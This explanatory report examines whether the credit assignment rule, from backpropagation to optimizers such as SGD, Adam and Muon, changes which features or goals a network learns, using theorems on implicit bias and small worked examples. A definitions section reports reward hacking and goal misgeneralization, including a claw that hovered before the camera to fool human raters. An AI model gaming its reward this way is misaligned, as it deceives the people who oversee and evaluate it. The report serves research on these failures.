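# Does the credit assignment rule shape which goals a trained network acquires?

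## What a credit assignment rule is and what it could change

In machine learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a system to change, and in which direction, after the system has done well or badly. An artificial neural network has anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers, but the feedback it gets in training is often a single score for its final output. A credit assignment rule is the procedure that turns that score into a separate change for every number. Researchers mostly compare these rules by how fast and how well networks learn under them. Whether the rule also affects which goals a network acquires, with the data, the reward and the network's design held fixed, is a different question, and asking it properly requires some additional concepts.

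### From an error to a change in every weight

A neural network is a calculation made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after applying a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Training changes the weights to reduce the *loss*, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. It uses the *gradient*, which lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. Moving each weight a small step against its gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats this over many batches of examples.

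The hard part is computing the gradient for weights deep inside the network. According to Ororbia's *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023), this is hard because an early unit's effect on the output depends on every connection downstream of it. Backpropagation, the standard solution, computes the exact gradient by passing errors backwards through the network (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, 1986).

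Two layers of weights are enough to see how. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, use a network without activation functions, in which an input $x$ produces hidden activity $h = W_0x$ and the hidden activity produces an output $y = Wh$. Write $e$ for the error, the target minus the output, and take half the squared error as the loss. Backpropagation then changes the two sets of weights in proportion to

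$$\Delta W \propto e\,h^{T}, \qquad \Delta W_0 \propto (W^{T}e)\,x^{T}.$$

A weight in the last layer changes by the error times the activity of the hidden unit that feeds it. For the first layer, the error must travel back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, so it is multiplied by $W^T$, which is $W$ with rows and columns swapped. If the hidden units have an activation function $\phi$, each unit's share of the error is also multiplied by the slope $\phi'$ at its current input, so a unit on a flat stretch of the curve receives no credit.

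Suppose an input of 1 feeds two hidden units through weights of 1 each, and the output combines them with weights 2 and −1, giving 1. If the target is 3, the error is 2, and backpropagation sends 2 × 2 = 4 to the first hidden unit and 2 × (−1) = −2 to the second. The weight into the first unit rises and the weight into the second falls, because the second unit lowers the output. With a step size of 0.1, updating all four weights once moves the output from 1 to 2.44.

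Reinforcement learning has no target output from which to subtract the network's output. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, called the *agent*, that takes *actions* in an environment and sometimes receives a number called a *reward*. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training looks for a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor. A reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, a problem the survey traces to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* adds a second difficulty. A predictor eventually gets the right answer and can move towards it, but an agent observes only what followed the action it took, never what would have followed a different one.

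Policy-gradient methods get round this by brute averaging. They make each action that the agent took more likely in proportion to its *advantage* $A_t$, an estimate of how much better things went than expected:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Good actions are sometimes blamed and bad ones credited, but these mistakes should mostly cancel over many episodes. Backpropagation still computes the gradient inside the sum.

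The same formula trains language models, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that it gives every token of an answer the same advantage, although answers to hard mathematics problems can run past 20,000 tokens. When a wrong tool call at the third turn of a long task is penalized, dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty.

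### The parts of the rule, and two senses of the term

Most of the training methods that matter here fit one template:

$$\Delta\theta = U\Big(\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,c_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over training samples and $t$ over the steps within a sample. An experimenter can change five things in it without touching the data or the reward.

- The backward path is the route by which errors reach earlier units, and it helps determine the signal $g$. Backpropagation uses $W^T$; feedback alignment, the proposal of Lillicrap and colleagues, puts a fixed random matrix in its place.
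- The derivative of each unit, the slope $\phi'$, also enters $g$. Units that fire all-or-nothing have no usable slope, so training them with gradients requires an invented one.
- Credit over time, $c$, sets how far back a reward reaches and which actions share in it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a range from one step at a time, as in the classic methods Q-learning and Sarsa, to the whole episode.
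- The weighting of samples, $w$, sets how much each answer or token counts in the update, for instance through caps on how far a single sample can pull.
- The optimizer's step, $U$, is the formula that turns the summed gradient into actual weight changes. SGD, Adam and Muon are the names that recur.

Not everyone would call all of this credit assignment. Ororbia lists the credit assignment process and the update rule, such as SGD or Adam, as separate components of a learning system. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, sort credit assignment mechanisms into exact gradients, approximate or implicit ones, local rules and energy-based objectives, and the choice of optimizer is not one of their categories. Pignatelli and colleagues reserve the bare term for credit over time. On this strict usage the backward path, the unit derivatives and credit over time are credit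 assignment, and the optimizer and the sample weights are something else. (The line is blurry in places: *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* files refinements of the policy-gradient objective under credit assignment too.)

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) use the term broadly in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argue that modifying the updates changes how learning determines "which weights get blamed for what part of the loss", so they count a new optimizer as a new credit assignment mechanism. Demski's definition is even broader and covers any way of turning feedback into improvements in strategy.

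From here on, this report uses "credit assignment rule" in the broad sense, which includes all five parts. A weight's update depends only on the final product of the template, whichever factor produced it, so the product is what matters for what networks learn. However, evidence about one part doesn't necessarily apply to another. Most experiments compare optimizers, and a difference between Adam and SGD is no evidence that a different backward path would matter. There is also little evidence about the strict sense at large scale, because large-scale training remains concentrated on backpropagation and its close relatives, as Al Mubasher and Awad document.

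### Reading a goal from behavior

No one can yet reliably read a network's goal from its weights, so experimenters infer it from what the network does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) counts a model's behavior as consistent with a goal in some setting if the behavior can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Behavior during training is usually consistent with many goals, so a network's *goal* here means whatever its competent behavior serves, judged by what it does when the candidate goals call for different actions. For example, a maze agent that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has the corner as its goal.

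*Conflict inputs* are test cases where the intended feature or goal calls for one output and an unintended one calls for another, such as a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports both the share of answers that match the object and the share that match the texture. With more than two classes, a network's answer can match neither, which a single number would hide.

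In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the equivalent for agents, using the example of the corner and the cheese. A level of a game is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended "proxy" goal is also optimal for the true one, as when the cheese is in the corner of the maze. A level is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, as when the cheese is in the middle.

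Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer decent evidence that it makes sense to attribute goals to small trained agents. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, and then trained some of them on a second object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences between new objects. No ranking of objects could have predicted the choices of agents that behaved erratically. All the agents learned with one algorithm, PPO, so the study shows how to measure a goal but not whether the credit assignment rule changes it.

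This report refers to three kinds of failure. The first, *shortcut learning*, is reliance on a feature that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere, as when a classifier recognizes cows by the grass under them and misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and also describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels or by location. It had learned location, but testing it on new pictures of the same kind could not have shown this, because all three solutions work on them.

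*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization closely related to shortcut learning, where the shortcut is in the reward function that the behavior seems to serve.

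*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the reward to earn high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the case of a simulated claw that human raters were supposed to reward for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it were grasping the ball.

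Much of the evidence about credit assignment rules comes from image classifiers and other networks that only output a label. A classifier's preference for one feature over another is only an analogue of a goal, because a classifier has no sequence of actions to steer, and nothing it does in one case makes up for an obstacle in another. The definition of Shah and colleagues, taken literally, would cover such a network, since sorting pictures by texture is a task and a texture-biased classifier performs it well, but that stretches the word "goal". The analogue is useful because both involve a similar choice between two explanations of the training signal. Because classifiers don't act over a sequence of steps, this evidence is easier to collect, but also weaker.

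### Two routes from the rule to the goal

The first way the rule could change a network's goals is by affecting which of several equally good solutions training reaches. Shah and colleagues describe an abstract case in which two settings of the weights both score well in training but behave differently at test. They say that which one training reaches depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training setup to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The rule is part of the setup, so it can contribute to this bias.

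A toy case shows that the credit assignment rule alone can determine which cue a network follows. Suppose a single linear unit has three inputs of size 1 that carry the intended evidence and one input of size 2 that carries an unintended cue. In training all four agree in sign, and the target is that sign (+1 or −1). Starting from zero weights, plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the size of its input and stops at 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 2/7. A rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient moves all the weights equally and stops at 1/5 each. Both fit the training data perfectly. If the cue is then reversed while the intended evidence stays positive, the first unit outputs 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7, matching the cue, and the second outputs 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5, matching the evidence. Neither rule favors the intended evidence in general, because the results swap if the evidence is the single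 strong input and the cue is spread over the three weak ones.

Real networks show the same kind of divergence. *Identity Crisis* (2019) reports that several popular optimizers all reached minimal training loss, but with different solutions whose predictions on test inputs differed drastically. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, finds that the optimizer can determine which function a network learns even when the *test* losses are statistically indistinguishable. Neither result concerns goals, but together they rule out the objection that equally good solutions might all be equivalent.

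The second route is through *fixed points*, the weight settings at which a rule, on average, makes no further change. Suppose a one-weight model must predict the numbers 0, 1 and 8 with a single guess. Gradient descent on the squared error settles at the mean, 3. A rule that moves the guess by the same small amount towards each example, however far away the example is, settles at the median, 1. Either rule would move the guess away from the other's fixed point. The two routes can therefore be told apart by taking a network trained with one rule and continuing to train it with the other. In the four-input example, the weights would not change, because the error is zero and both rules have stopped making updates.

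Rules in actual use differ in this way. *Same Error, Different Function* cites results that the points where Adam comes to rest generally differ from those where the gradient of the loss is zero, and that on some simple problems Adam may never reach the minimum. The effect can be larger in reinforcement learning, where many methods learn a *value*, the expected return from a situation, by repeatedly applying an update. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that the fixed point of this update is the value of a particular policy. An update built around a different policy has a different fixed point.

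Selection among ties matters most for shortcuts and goal misgeneralization, because there the training signal barely separates the candidates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this. If the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, then some policy counts as good enough in training but still pursues the proxy goal after deployment. As they point out, the theorem doesn't show whether training will find that policy, and this is what a tie-breaking rule would influence.

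In reward hacking there is normally no tie. The hack gets at least as much reward as the honest solution, and often more, so a rule that reliably increases reward will tend to arrive at the hack once the agent has found it. The rule's bias may still affect whether the agent finds it at all, which matters because training is finite. But to keep an agent away from a higher-reward hack that it has already found, a rule needs a fixed point somewhere other than at maximum reward. In the three-number example, the median rule gives the outlying 8 no more pull than the 0, and the 8 could represent the reward from a rare exploit. The worry is that the same rule would also ignore a rare reward that the designers wanted. Different fixed points can also matter for shortcuts and misgeneralization, but a rule can affect those without them.

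### What an isolating test requires

To attribute a difference in goals to the rule, an experimenter has to train networks that differ only in the rule, with the same data in the same order and the same reward, architecture and starting weights. The experimenter then has to repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because starting weights alone can change which solution a network learns, and a difference between rules means little unless it exceeds the spread between seeds. Scoring must use conflict inputs, since ordinary test data reward both solutions. The experimenter also has to check competence, so that a network that failed to learn isn't mistaken for one with an unusual goal.

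Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, come close to this design. They trained small networks on a task in which the label is the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a single stronger cue agrees with the label about 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. They compared SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon, using the same data, starting weights and batch order for all three within each of three seeds. On test cases where the cue matched the label, the optimizers scored 98%, 96% and 99% respectively. On conflict cases, where it did not, they scored 36%, 38% and 25%. With two possible labels, 25% means that the Muon network gave the cue's answer three times in four. All three could learn much of the vote rule, since they rose to about 80% overall when Zhang and Liu removed the cue from training. The order changed in a second task, where the label depended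 on pairs of signals and the cue was weaker. Muon scored highest on conflict cases there, with 83%, compared with 82% for SGD with momentum and 72% for Adam.

Even this comparison does not fully isolate the optimizer's effect, because Zhang and Liu tuned the learning rate, the size of each step, separately for each optimizer. Using the same learning rate throughout would hardly be better, since a step size that suits one optimizer can leave another half-trained. The conflict inputs can be faulty too. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) re-examines the standard set of 1,280 images that pair the shape of one object with the texture of another. It finds that the two cues are often not cleanly separated, which makes any preference score computed from them less reliable.

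Agents add a further complication that careful experimental design can't remove, because they collect their own training data by acting. Once two rules produce slightly different policies, the agents visit different places and learn from different experience, even if the environment and reward are identical. An experimenter can train both agents on one fixed set of recorded experience, which isolates the update but gives up exploration. Alternatively, the experimenter can let each agent explore and accept that the measured effect of the rule includes the effect of the experience it led the agent to collect.

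## Which of many equally good solutions the optimizer reaches

The optimizer is the easiest part of the credit assignment rule to study on its own. In supervised learning, unlike with exploring agents, researchers can train models with different optimizers on exactly the same examples. For simple models, they can also use proofs of which solutions particular optimizers reach to predict when changing the optimizer will change the feature a model relies on.

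### Three update formulas

Write $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples and moves straight against it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

If every batch contains all the data, this is plain gradient descent. A common addition is momentum, which replaces $g_t$ with a running total of recent gradients.

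Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}),\qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}),\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, note that if $\epsilon$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are all zero, Adam becomes sign descent, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$, because dividing each gradient by its own size leaves only its sign. Sign descent is the usual simplified stand-in for Adam. If one weight has a gradient of 0.3 and another has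 0.001, SGD moves the first weight 300 times as far as the second, while sign descent moves both the same distance.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. The singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ splits a gradient matrix $G$ into separate patterns, each of which links one direction in a layer's input to one direction in its output. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of these patterns, the singular values. Muon takes the momentum-averaged gradient and sets every nonzero strength to one:

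$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^{\top}.$$

Sign descent evens out the changes to individual weights, while Muon evens out the changes to patterns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists the language model DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with Muon.

### Endpoints in linear models

A linear model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways. All of these solutions have zero loss, so something else has to determine which one training reaches.

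With squared loss, gradient descent from zero ends at the exact fit whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of training inputs, and only one exact fit has this form. Every other exact fit equals that one plus a nonzero vector at right angles to it, so its norm is larger. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that step size, batch size and momentum do not change this endpoint, provided training converges to an exact fit. Without momentum, gradient descent from any other starting point reaches the exact fit nearest to that point.

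Classifiers need a different treatment, because the usual logistic loss never quite reaches zero. If a linear model can separate the two classes, larger weights always lower the loss a little more, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent settles on the direction that solves

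$$\max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\ \min_n\ y_n\, w^{\top} x_n,$$

where $y_n$ is the label of example $n$, +1 or −1. The inner minimum is the *margin*, the score of the example that the classifier gets right most narrowly. As the weights grow, the loss on each example shrinks exponentially with its score, so the narrowest examples soon supply nearly all of the gradient and the weights become a combination of those examples alone. The theorem assumes separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough fixed step size. The starting point doesn't matter.

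The classifier converges to its final direction extremely slowly, however. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance to that direction falls only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Other optimizers reach different solutions because they measure the size of a step differently. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given size, to a first approximation. If size means Euclidean length, this is gradient descent. If it means the largest change to any single weight (the max-norm), it is sign descent, and if it means the largest singular value (the spectral norm), it is Muon without momentum. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, on separable data with exponential loss and bounded steps, steepest descent reaches the largest margin in its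 own norm, which replaces the Euclidean norm in the formula above. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without $\epsilon$ also reaches the largest max-norm margin. Fan and colleagues extend this result to problems with many classes and, in that setting, also prove that exact spectral descent reaches the largest spectral-norm margin.

The max-norm limits each weight separately, so a classifier can raise every weight to the limit without lowering any other. The Euclidean norm limits the sum of the squared weights, so putting more weight on a faint input leaves less for a strong one, where it would help more.

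Under squared loss, methods do not always reach the smallest solution in their own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two data points and three weights in which the endpoint depends on the step size and differs from the smallest-norm solution even for infinitely small steps. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon's bias under squared loss is neither that of normalized gradient descent nor a bias toward the smallest sum of singular values.

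### One training example, two features

A larger version of the earlier four-input example shows what these endpoints mean for shortcuts. Suppose the only training input is $x = (3;\,1,1,1,1)$, with target 1. The first coordinate is a shortcut, and the other four together carry the intended feature.

Under gradient descent from zero, every update is a multiple of $x$, so the weights end at $x/13$, where $13 = 3^2 + 4\cdot 1^2$. Under sign descent, all five weights grow equally until they reach $1/7$ (the steps must shrink towards the end, or the weights will hover around this value). Both models output exactly 1 on the training input. The conflict input $(-3;\,1,1,1,1)$ reverses the shortcut and leaves the intended feature unchanged. On this input, the gradient descent model follows the shortcut and outputs $-9/13 + 4/13 = -5/13$, while the sign descent model follows the intended feature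 and outputs $-3/7 + 4/7 = +1/7$.

Full Adam reaches the same solution as sign descent here. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a lemma about least-squares problems that equal-sized weights, with signs given by $X^{\top}y$, can fit exactly. On these problems, Adam and the related methods AdaGrad and RMSProp all reach those weights when started from zero.

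*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of optimizers that replace Adam's square root with an adjustable exponent $p$, so that the update divides by $v^p$. The update resembles SGD with momentum at $p = 0$ and Adam at $p = 1/2$. In the five-weight example, each weight ends up proportional to its input's size raised to the power $1-2p$, and the model switches from the shortcut to the intended feature at $p \approx 0.37$. In Zhang and colleagues' own controlled experiments, the effects of the learning rate mostly disappeared when they compared networks at the same training loss, but the effects of $p$ on how the updates were spread over the weights remained. This makes it somewhat less likely that differences between optimizers are just differences in tuning, although Zhang and colleagues measured the updates, not what the networks did on conflict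 inputs.

Suppose the shortcut has size $k$ instead of 3. Gradient descent in effect compares sums of squares, so it follows the shortcut when $k^2$ is greater than 4, or $k$ is greater than 2. Sign descent compares sums of sizes, so it follows the shortcut when $k$ is greater than 4. The two disagree only when $k$ lies between 2 and 4, so the choice of optimizer matters only when the data leave the features fairly evenly matched.

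Sign descent is no safer in general, because exchanging the features reverses the result, as in the four-input example. If the first coordinate carries the intended feature and the other four carry the shortcut (perhaps a background texture spread thinly over a picture), the weights stay the same and the conflict input becomes $(3;\,-1,-1,-1,-1)$. Gradient descent then gives the right sign (+5/13) and sign descent the wrong one (−1/7), because gradient descent is biased towards strong inputs and sign descent towards numerous ones.

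Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar reversal in a real network. They trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position also indicated the label. On test images without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

### The optimizers that people actually run

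The theorems mostly describe cleaned-up versions of Adam and Muon, and the details they leave out can change the endpoint.

One such detail is Adam's $\epsilon$. Gradients shrink during training, and eventually $\sqrt{v}$ becomes small compared with $\epsilon$. The denominator is then nearly the same for every weight, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In experiments, Fan and colleagues saw the weights move first towards the max-norm solution and later towards the Euclidean one. They think this switch happens unrealistically late for commonly used values of $\epsilon$, which seems right given the default of $10^{-8}$.

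Even in a linear model, Adam's bias can depend on batch size. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that on some data sets, Adam with one example per step reaches the *Euclidean* margin, while full-batch Adam reaches the max-norm margin. With one example per step, $v$ averages the squares of single-example gradients. In these data sets, all the coordinates of any one example have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). Each example therefore adds the same amount to $v$ for every weight, and dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ scales all the updates equally instead of evening out their sizes. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam settled on a third direction, closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam's was. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size if its momentum is close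 enough to 1.

Muon also departs from its own theory by approximating its update. Finding the singular values at every step would take too much computation, so Muon divides the gradient matrix by its overall size plus a small constant and then applies a fixed polynomial five times. This pushes the singular values towards one but doesn't make them equal. Muon needs a matrix with several singular values to differ from gradient descent, so here the five-weight example has its inputs and weights on the diagonals of 5 × 5 matrices. Exact Muon gives every diagonal weight 1/7, as sign descent did. With the standard polynomial, the strong entry of each update is about 1.12 and the weak ones are about 0.80. The trained model then outputs about −0.02 on the conflict input instead of +1/7, so the approximation alone returns it to the shortcut.

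*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves a broader result for separable data. With a fixed number of polynomial rounds and any positive constant in the denominator, Muon converges to the same direction as gradient descent rather than to the spectral margin. This happens because, as in Adam's second phase, the update becomes a multiple of the gradient once the gradient is much smaller than the constant. Letting the number of rounds grow slowly during training recovers the spectral margin.

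Their theorem probably doesn't apply to most training in practice, though. For logistic loss without momentum, it requires a learning rate of at most $4\epsilon/(R^2u_K)$, where $\epsilon$ is now Muon's constant, $R$ is the size of the largest input and $u_K$ is the largest factor by which the polynomial rounds can magnify a singular value. At the default settings $u_K$ is at least 485, so with inputs of size 1 the learning rate would have to be below one billionth. People train with rates many thousands of times higher. The case with no constant may be more informative about ordinary training, and Wu and colleagues show that Muon can end at neither margin in that case.

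### The 2017 case against Adam

Wilson and colleagues originally used their lemma to argue against Adam and similar methods. They constructed a data set in which the first feature equals the label, two more features are always 1, and each remaining feature appears in only one training example. An adaptive method gives all of these features weights of the same size. On a new example, the two constant features outweigh the informative one, so the model labels everything positive and can be wrong almost half the time. SGD makes no errors on the same data unless positive examples are rare. They concluded that adaptive methods tend to give "undue influence to spurious features". They supported this with experiments on four practical tasks in image classification, language modeling and parsing, where SGD, with or without momentum, did better on held-out data even when the adaptive methods had lower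 training loss.

*Dissecting Adam* (2017) suggests that the problem probably comes from reducing updates to their signs, not from adaptivity as such. It describes an adaptive method called M-SVAG that rescales each weight's update without reducing it to a sign. The construction of Wilson and colleagues does not apply to M-SVAG, although this doesn't prove that M-SVAG generalizes well. The later margin theorems are consistent with this explanation, since they put Adam and sign descent at the same endpoint.

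The 2017 claim that the two families of methods find different solutions has held up, but the ranking of those solutions has not. Swapping the features in the five-weight example reverses the ranking, and so did changing the brightness of one pixel. Pascanu and colleagues cite work by Amari and others according to which preconditioning, the general term for rescaling gradients before a step, should help when labels are noisy and hurt when they are clean.

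### Deep networks with the same error

No theorem this precise covers deep networks in general. Fan and colleagues cite a proof for networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. It shows that steepest descent reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but the margin at that point may not be the largest. Evidence about ordinary networks therefore has to come from experiments.

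*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, a position paper by Pascanu and colleagues, argues that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. Its main example is forgetting. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. Starting from identical weights, the networks trained with Shampoo forgot the earlier versions least, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In a second test, where the digits arrived two classes at a time, the network trained with Adam retained high accuracy only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help.

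Their other example is an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. Small weights then barely move, and training tends to leave many of them near zero. Learning is slower, but the network is easier to prune. Pascanu and colleagues raise the objection that this bias could be built into the architecture instead, since rewriting the model so that each weight is a power of some underlying number has the same effect. They reply that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can't change its architecture but can change the optimizer. These examples show that an optimizer can affect more than accuracy, but they are closer to thought experiments than to a systematic test, as they acknowledge, and neither forgetting nor sparsity is a goal.

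*Same Error, Different Function* provides much more thorough measurements. It trains networks to predict how much the price of an S&P 500 stock will fluctuate the next day, given the previous 100 days. It trains four architectures with each of SGD, Adam and Muon, using 13 random seeds per combination and 564,795 held-out observations. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 had test errors that did not differ significantly. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the errors are equal, and only 31 pairs passed a test for differing by less than 0.005, where typical scores are about 0.58. Contrary to the 2017 ranking, Adam had the lowest average error in all four architectures, though none of its leads over SGD was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

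The most informative evidence comes from a smaller set of 36 runs in which the optimizers shared both starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, switching the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as changing the starting weights under the same optimizer. The exception was Adam against Muon in the Transformer, where the two changes were about equal in size. Predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. In the simplest architecture, a multilayer perceptron, SGD and Adam had errors within 0.00002 of each other, but their predictions were 0.059 apart.

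These differences are between whole training recipes, not just update formulas. Each optimizer had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay. Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero, so it also favors solutions with small weights. In the multilayer perceptron, it was set to 0.91 for Muon and 0.0018 for SGD. One SGD configuration also trained for 7 passes through the data, while the configurations it was compared with trained for 50.

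Some of the networks had also not converged. When the experimenters cut the learning rate of SGD-trained perceptrons to a tenth of its value, the training loss started to fall further and the loss surface around the weights became about three times as sharply curved. The original learning rate had been holding these networks in place, so theorems about where training ends after unlimited time describe a point they had not reached.

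The optimizers also led networks to use different information. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, Adam produced models that relied mostly on the most recent days, while Muon produced models that also drew heavily on earlier days. This resembles reliance on different features, but no stretch of the past is the "intended" one here, so the results can't show which model took a shortcut. The differences also affected trading decisions. In a portfolio simulation that included the training years, two perceptrons that ranked stocks earned nearly the same return for the risk they took (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411), but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings per day and the other 10.5%. The optimizer that produced the least trading varied by architecture. It was Muon for the perceptrons and SGD for the LSTMs and convolutional networks.

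## The order in which features are learned and its effect on shortcuts

Training usually stops well before the endpoints that the theorems describe, and at that point a network may have learned some features fully and others hardly at all. The optimizer affects the order in which the network learns features, so it can change which ones the network relies on even where every optimizer would eventually reach the same solution.

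*Simplicity bias* is the tendency to learn strong or simple features first and complex ones later or never. Gradient descent from small initial weights shows this bias strongly, but an idealized version of Muon does not.

### One component at a time, or all at once

The difference already appears in a network with two layers of weights and no activation functions, whose output is $\hat y = VUx$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, everything this network can learn is in the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. Singular value decomposition, which Muon also applies to gradients, splits this matrix into components. Each component links an input direction to an output direction, and its singular value $s$ measures how strong that link is in the data. A fully trained network gives each component exactly the strength $s$.

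Write $\sigma$ for the strength that a component has reached so far. It is the product of a first-layer strength $u$ and a second-layer strength $v$, which stay equal if they start equal. Gradient descent changes each one in proportion to the other, because the error reaches $u$ through $v$:

$$\dot u = v\,(s-\sigma),\qquad \dot v = u\,(s-\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot\sigma = 2\sigma\,(s-\sigma).$$

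The growth rate of $\sigma$ is proportional to $\sigma$ itself, so a component that starts near zero stays there for a while, then rises abruptly and levels off at $s$. The wait is proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting size.

Suppose one component has $s = 4$ and another has $s = 1$, and both start at 0.001. The strong component reaches half its final value at time 1.04, and the weak one does so at time 3.45. At time 1.61, the strong component has reached 99% of its final value, while the weak one has reached only about 2%. The loss hardly changes between the two rises because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss could still fall.

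Idealized Muon sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to one, so $u$ and $v$ grow at speed 1 whatever $s$ is, and

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2,\, s).$$

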